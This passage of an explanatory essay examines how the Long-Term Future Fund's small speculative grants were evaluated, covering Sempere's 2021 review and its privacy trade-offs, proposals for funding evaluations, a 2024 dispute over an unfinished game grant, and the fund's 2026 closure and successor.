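Ought's work became Elicit, an AI tool for finding and summarising research papers, which split off as a separate company in 2023. An evaluator in June 2021 could not have counted that outcome, but the LTFF's $60,000 probably had little to do with it. According to EA Funds, the managers thought in November 2018 that Ought was held back more by hiring than by money, and they made a small grant partly to show what kind of organisation they wanted to support. The next grant was partly meant to give Ought another source of income, because two other funders were providing almost all of its money. The grants could have achieved those aims even if Elicit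 had never existed.

Metaculus had about 10,000 registered users when it applied in 2019, and it was still active seven years later. In February 2026 it introduced FutureEval, a site for measuring how well AI systems forecast, and in May it announced a summer tournament for forecasting bots. It also hosted that year's contest for readers of Alexander's blog, with a $10,000 prize pool, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. This is a good record for a forecasting site, but it doesn't show whether the grant paid for the full-time leader Habryka wanted or the network of linked questions Metaculus had proposed to build.

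A grant can also look worse over a longer horizon. Sempere rated Kocherga "as successful as expected," but it later faded away. The longer an evaluator waits, the more other donors and later decisions will have contributed to what the grantee has become.

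## How should small speculative grants be evaluated, and did anyone continue the work?

Sempere wrote a private document that went through the grantees one by one, and he gave it to some of the LTFF's managers. Some of them found it at least somewhat useful. Deciding how much to show everyone else was harder. In June 2021 he listed five options in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?*:

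1. Publish every assessment, including the negative ones.
2. Publish all but the most embarrassing ones, with a summary of the totals.
3. Publish only the positive ones, with the summary.
4. Publish two, one about a person who had given permission and one about a fairly public figure, with the summary.
5. Publish only the summary.

Sempere chose the fourth option because it seemed the least risky. Some grantees would find a public assessment stressful or unfair, or would want to be left alone. Researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a negative review could lead others to treat them poorly. Sempere thought most of them had probably taken a risky bet with a high expected value and lost, which is not misconduct. His assessments were also speculative, and a mistake could do disproportionate harm to the grantee.

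Publishing only the positive assessments would not have fully protected the other grantees, because the payout reports name everyone who received a grant. A reader could infer that anyone missing had failed, left little trace online, or was one of the five Sempere had excluded. Omitting only the most embarrassing assessments would have left readers with just a handful of names to consider.

Commenters suggested other ways to protect people, but these had similar weaknesses. One was to let grantees veto publication, in which case Sempere would say only whether the assessment was positive. But people with good ratings would have little reason to use a veto, so using one would suggest a bad rating. Another was to remove the names, but anyone could identify an unnamed Moscow venue from the payout report. Before a 2019 grantee offered to let Sempere publish their assessment, another commenter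 had already assumed that this person was among the five he had left out.

The case for publishing more is that donors would understand the fund better and readers could correct errors. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), published about a week after the LTFF evaluation, Sempere estimated that the evaluation had contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones across 24 grants (his table has 23). If he had published everything, it might have included seriously wrong verdicts on one or two named people, but they could also have pointed out the mistakes.

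### Applicants, organisations and drafts

A commenter worried that if outside evaluations became common, people would stop applying for grants for fear of failing publicly. This worry applies most to a fund like the LTFF, whose failures can easily look like waste. Outsiders often don't know what a grantee did or why the managers chose them. The commenter saw no easy way to encourage careful evaluations without also getting careless ones, and thought strict standards for evaluations could scare off useful critics.

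A former guest manager of the LTFF thought that if the fund published its reasons for rejecting projects, fewer people would apply and many would complain. Someone else replied that willingness to apply on those terms might be a sign of a good project, and that silence could be worse for a project than published reasons. Their example was the EA Hotel, which housed people working on effective altruism projects. Some insiders doubted its value but said little about it openly, and what they did say was very useful to the people running it.

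Sempere thought it was fair to evaluate organisations and public figures publicly. A commenter agreed about any organisation that asks the public for money, but was unsure about those that get their money from a fund that raises it from the public. Most LTFF grantees were in the second group. The fund itself clearly asks the public for money, which is a reason to evaluate it publicly even if assessments of individuals stay private.

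Participants agreed more about sharing drafts with the organisations being evaluated. One commenter said that, in their experience, organisations care about details an evaluator considers irrelevant, and an evaluator who gets these wrong loses credibility even if the conclusions stand. Aaron Gertler thought readers were right to react this way, because the errors they notice suggest how many they have missed. Sempere accepted this. Sharing a draft takes time, but another participant suggested limiting this by stating in the first email when the evaluation will come out and how much time the evaluator has for discussion. The evaluator can summarise the reply accurately instead of printing it in full, and should revise the text in response to valid objections.

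### Who should do the work, and who should pay?

Sempere thought the reports that grantees already sent to CEA might be used to streamline and automate evaluations. Researchers could describe unpublished work in them, which would help with the biggest weakness of his web searches, but grantees would be evaluating their own work. A commenter later proposed a form on which grantees would see what they had promised in their application and report how it went, with a person auditing some answers at random. Another commenter doubted that this would make the answers trustworthy and preferred outside evaluators, even if they only checked whether each project had happened and skipped the smallest grants.

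Grantees may also never see the form. When Scott Alexander asked his grantees for updates, many told him the request had gone to spam, according to Astral Codex Ten. A funder could hold back part of the money until a report arrives, but that would be hard on someone living on the grant.

The executive director of EA Funds suggested paying outside evaluators $2,000 for any evaluation that earned more than 120 karma (the EA Forum's measure of readers' votes), regardless of its conclusions. The director wanted to avoid rewarding, or appearing to reward, people for saying what the fund wanted to hear, but also didn't want to pay for shallow work. He or she admitted that people could game the rule.

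Karma is a poor measure of an evaluation's depth. Sempere's review of longtermist organisations received 193 karma, while a 2024 post centred on a single LTFF grant received 209. In the discussion of Eevee's (2023) *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a user called Larks said they had done something similar for many years. It grew into a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and although the posts got a lot of karma, so did many that took much less effort. Larks was never sure how many people the work helped.

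Others proposed setting aside a share of the budget for evaluation. One suggested 2 percent, or $60,000 for three years of grants at $1 million a year, and thought a very competent person could do a good review for that amount in four to six months. Another thought 2 to 8 percent was reasonable but doubted that funders would like it. For the LTFF's whole history, 2 percent would have been almost $700,000, or about $850 per grant.

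### What the funds planned in 2020 and 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund invited questions on the EA Forum in December 2020, six months before Sempere's evaluation came out. Adam Gleave, one of its managers, said that all grantees had to report how they spent their money. He said the managers reviewed people who reapplied, as they had planned in 2019, and also looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly. He wanted to be more systematic, but many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation, so the fund would probably evaluate only a small percentage.

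Gleave thought the choice of which grants to evaluate should depend on the purpose. The fund could look at grants that had divided its managers or that it hoped to repeat if it wanted to improve later decisions, and at grants that donors had disputed or that involved possible conflicts of interest if it wanted to be held accountable. He particularly wanted to know whether the fund should require broad agreement or pay for anything that excites at least one manager. The managers' old scores could help, because they show which grants had split opinion.

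These are sensible ways to learn from a few cases, but neither gives a success rate for the fund. That would need a random sample, perhaps weighted toward larger grants, and even that would leave out rejected applications. Gleave knew of none that had turned out really well, but he hadn't checked systematically and would only hear about those that someone else had funded.

In replies in 2021, EA Funds described two kinds of evaluation. One would help the managers make better decisions, and would be private because it would include blunt judgments about which grantees had succeeded. It might happen that year. The other would show donors the track record, "especially aiming to find and communicate the biggest successes", and probably would not happen that year. Both depended on hiring more people. Donors can't tell from a list of successes chosen by the fund how much it spent to get them.

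### Sempere's later evaluations

Sempere's next evaluation, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, covered organisations instead of individuals and was openly critical. The former guest manager of the LTFF described it as partly a test of making negative information public. Sempere also wanted to see whether he could evaluate such groups numerically, as GiveWell does in global health. He did not produce numerical evaluations, because he would have had to resolve many uncertainties about each group and convert its impact into a common unit.

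Sempere's most quantitative assessment covered the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. ALLFED's own model gave about a 95 percent chance that extra money for its field would do more good than extra money for reducing AI risk. When Sempere put in his own numbers, he got about 50 percent. He thought this still made a solid case for working on the problem, but he was unsure how well ALLFED was doing that work.

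His assessment of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was much cruder. He skimmed its researchers' past work and classed about five as aligned with longtermist priorities, four as uncertain, and 14 as unaligned or unproductive. Few people would want a stranger to judge a $30,000 research grant this way in public. He called the assessment an "unmitigated inside view", and commenters called it "almost unfairly subjective".

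Sempere's LTFF table lacked a measure of total value, which a method he tried in 2022 could have supplied. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere 2022), he asked six researchers, including Gooen, to estimate the value of nine grants relative to one another. The participants first compared pairs of grants in an app. Then they compared the grants in each category with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets of answers, they gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again.

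The first two methods often gave such different results that one person's 90 percent intervals for the same grant did not overlap. After the discussion, different researchers' intervals mostly did overlap. For the first grant in the list, one person's interval ran from 48 to 90 and another's from −16 to 54, a narrow overlap, while a third person's ran from 0.1 to 1,000, wide enough to overlap with almost any other. Sempere took the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, since the participants may have learned from each other or just felt pressure to agree. He suggested having a separate group estimate the same grants independently.

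Many of the researchers assigned most of the value to one grant. One researcher gave 71 percent to GovAI, an Oxford group studying the global politics of AI, and 21 percent to the runner-up. Participants widely saw several other grants as nearly worthless. This pattern is consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution, though the numbers are judgements rather than measured effects.

Sempere put the total time at 20 to 40 hours, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. From this he estimated that evaluating every grant in effective altruism, perhaps 300 to 1,000 a year, would take 0.5 to 2 full-time staff. At the same rate, evaluating the LTFF's 820 or so grants would take one person one to two years. This estimate is probably too low, because Sempere had picked people who already knew Open Philanthropy's grants, while an evaluator of the LTFF would have to find out what hundreds of little-known individuals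 had done.

For important decisions, Sempere recommended spelling out each step by which a grant might have an effect. As a quick example he gave a 12 percent chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30 percent chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90 percent chance that DeepMind would be the builder. He supposed that GovAI raised the chance of this going well from 50 to 55 percent. The reduction in existential risk is then

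0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 0.16 percentage points.

Sempere reported 0.081, half as much, apparently because he included an extra factor of 50 percent. The error is small compared with the uncertainty, since he got 0.52 when he replaced the single numbers with ranges. Being able to find it supports his argument for this method, that readers can check each part. Readers could not find a similar mistake in a bare rating of "more successful than expected".

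### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where to give, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 along with Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) found no clear reason to give an extra dollar to one fund over the other. Giving What We Can recommended both and planned to split its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

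The evaluations aimed to decide which grantmakers to trust, which took less work than following up hundreds of grants. The team had an average of about 10 researcher-days per organisation, including planning and communication. For the Longview fund, Townsend read internal documents and the reasoning behind a selection of grants. He acknowledged that his team lacked deep expertise and that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant is good or harmful. A recommendation based on such evidence is mostly an endorsement of how a fund chooses grants. Donors can't learn from it how many of those grants worked, and a commenter on the evaluations complained that there were still essentially no follow-up assessments of LTFF grants.

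### The video-game dispute of 2024

Nicolae (2024), a forum user, made the same complaint in *Review of Past Grants* on 3 June 2024, citing a $100,000 LTFF grant made to Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The grant was to develop and market a game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. Nicolae also claimed to have found numerous other cases, "many even worse", but did not list them.

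The grant's main evaluator, a fund manager, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and probably would not have made it again. The LTFF had approved it when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. The manager added that most early-stage ventures produce nothing and $100,000 buys only two to five months of engineering at market salaries. Another person at the fund believed the developer had worked the promised hours.

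Even a finished game would have been hard to evaluate. Two LTFF managers disagreed about how much an earlier, well-known game about an AI that makes paperclips had achieved. It had more than 450,000 players in 11 days, but as far as one manager knew, it had almost no traceable long-term effect. The other, who had evaluated this grant, knew several people who had picked up AI safety ideas from the paperclip game and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000.

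One commenter separated two questions that had been conflated in the discussion. Whether a video or game will influence anyone is hard to predict, but someone paid to make one should nearly always produce it. A fund could quickly check whether each grant of this kind had produced the promised work, and save more laborious evaluation for a sample. The commenter wanted the sample to be fair, since neither Nicolae's example nor a fund's favourite successes would show what was typical.

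In a reply, the fund agreed that it should publish more retrospective evaluation. It had commissioned some work but was unhappy with the results, and it expected to prioritize finding better solutions in the next half of the year. It also asked Nicolae for the other cases, to compare them with grantees' six-monthly progress reports. A large mismatch would suggest that the fund needed to explain its grants better. It could also mean that the grantees' reports were too favourable, a possibility the reply did not mention.

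Sempere's evaluation had barely influenced this debate. One participant said that EA Funds had never published an assessment of grants it had made. The participant had not known about the LTFF evaluation until someone pointed it out, but thought that a review of two dozen grants from one fund barely weakened the claim.

### The closure and the new fund

The LTFF announced its closure on 11 August 2026. Lowe Lundin announced its replacement the same day, according to *Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

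*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for closing the fund, which its writer, a fund manager, offered as personal views. Many other funders had begun making AI safety grants since 2017. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable, and full-time grantmaking gave people little chance to develop deep views of their own. Some of the grants the writer had liked most, such as those to individuals and companies, also created legal work and risk for CEA. The writer did not cite poor results as a reason for closing the fund.

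The managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves and give about $0.9 million to the new fund. They did not pass on the LTFF's name, because the writer thought its track record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". If so, a retrospective evaluation would still be useful, especially if it sorted grants by who recommended them. Much of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had started, where funders choose which evaluators to defer to and how much. To choose well, funders would need to know how those evaluators' earlier grants had turned out.

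EA Funds said the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. It called the fund "highly impactful" and said many good organisations had received their first money from it. Neither announcement cited a retrospective evaluation to support these claims, whether Sempere's, the work the fund had commissioned, or any later one.

The Transformative AI Fund makes early-stage grants in AI safety and governance, typically below $150,000, and expects most of them to yield little or nothing. Lundin's team promised quarterly reports that would include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026, and asked donors to judge the fund by those reports. Grants that had to be kept private would appear only in the totals. The team also planned to publish representative explanations of its choices.

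Giving What We Can decided that its evaluation of the LTFF could not be applied to a new team. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* records that EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. The fund's oldest grants will be well under a year old by then, and Sempere had wanted to wait at least two years before looking for results.
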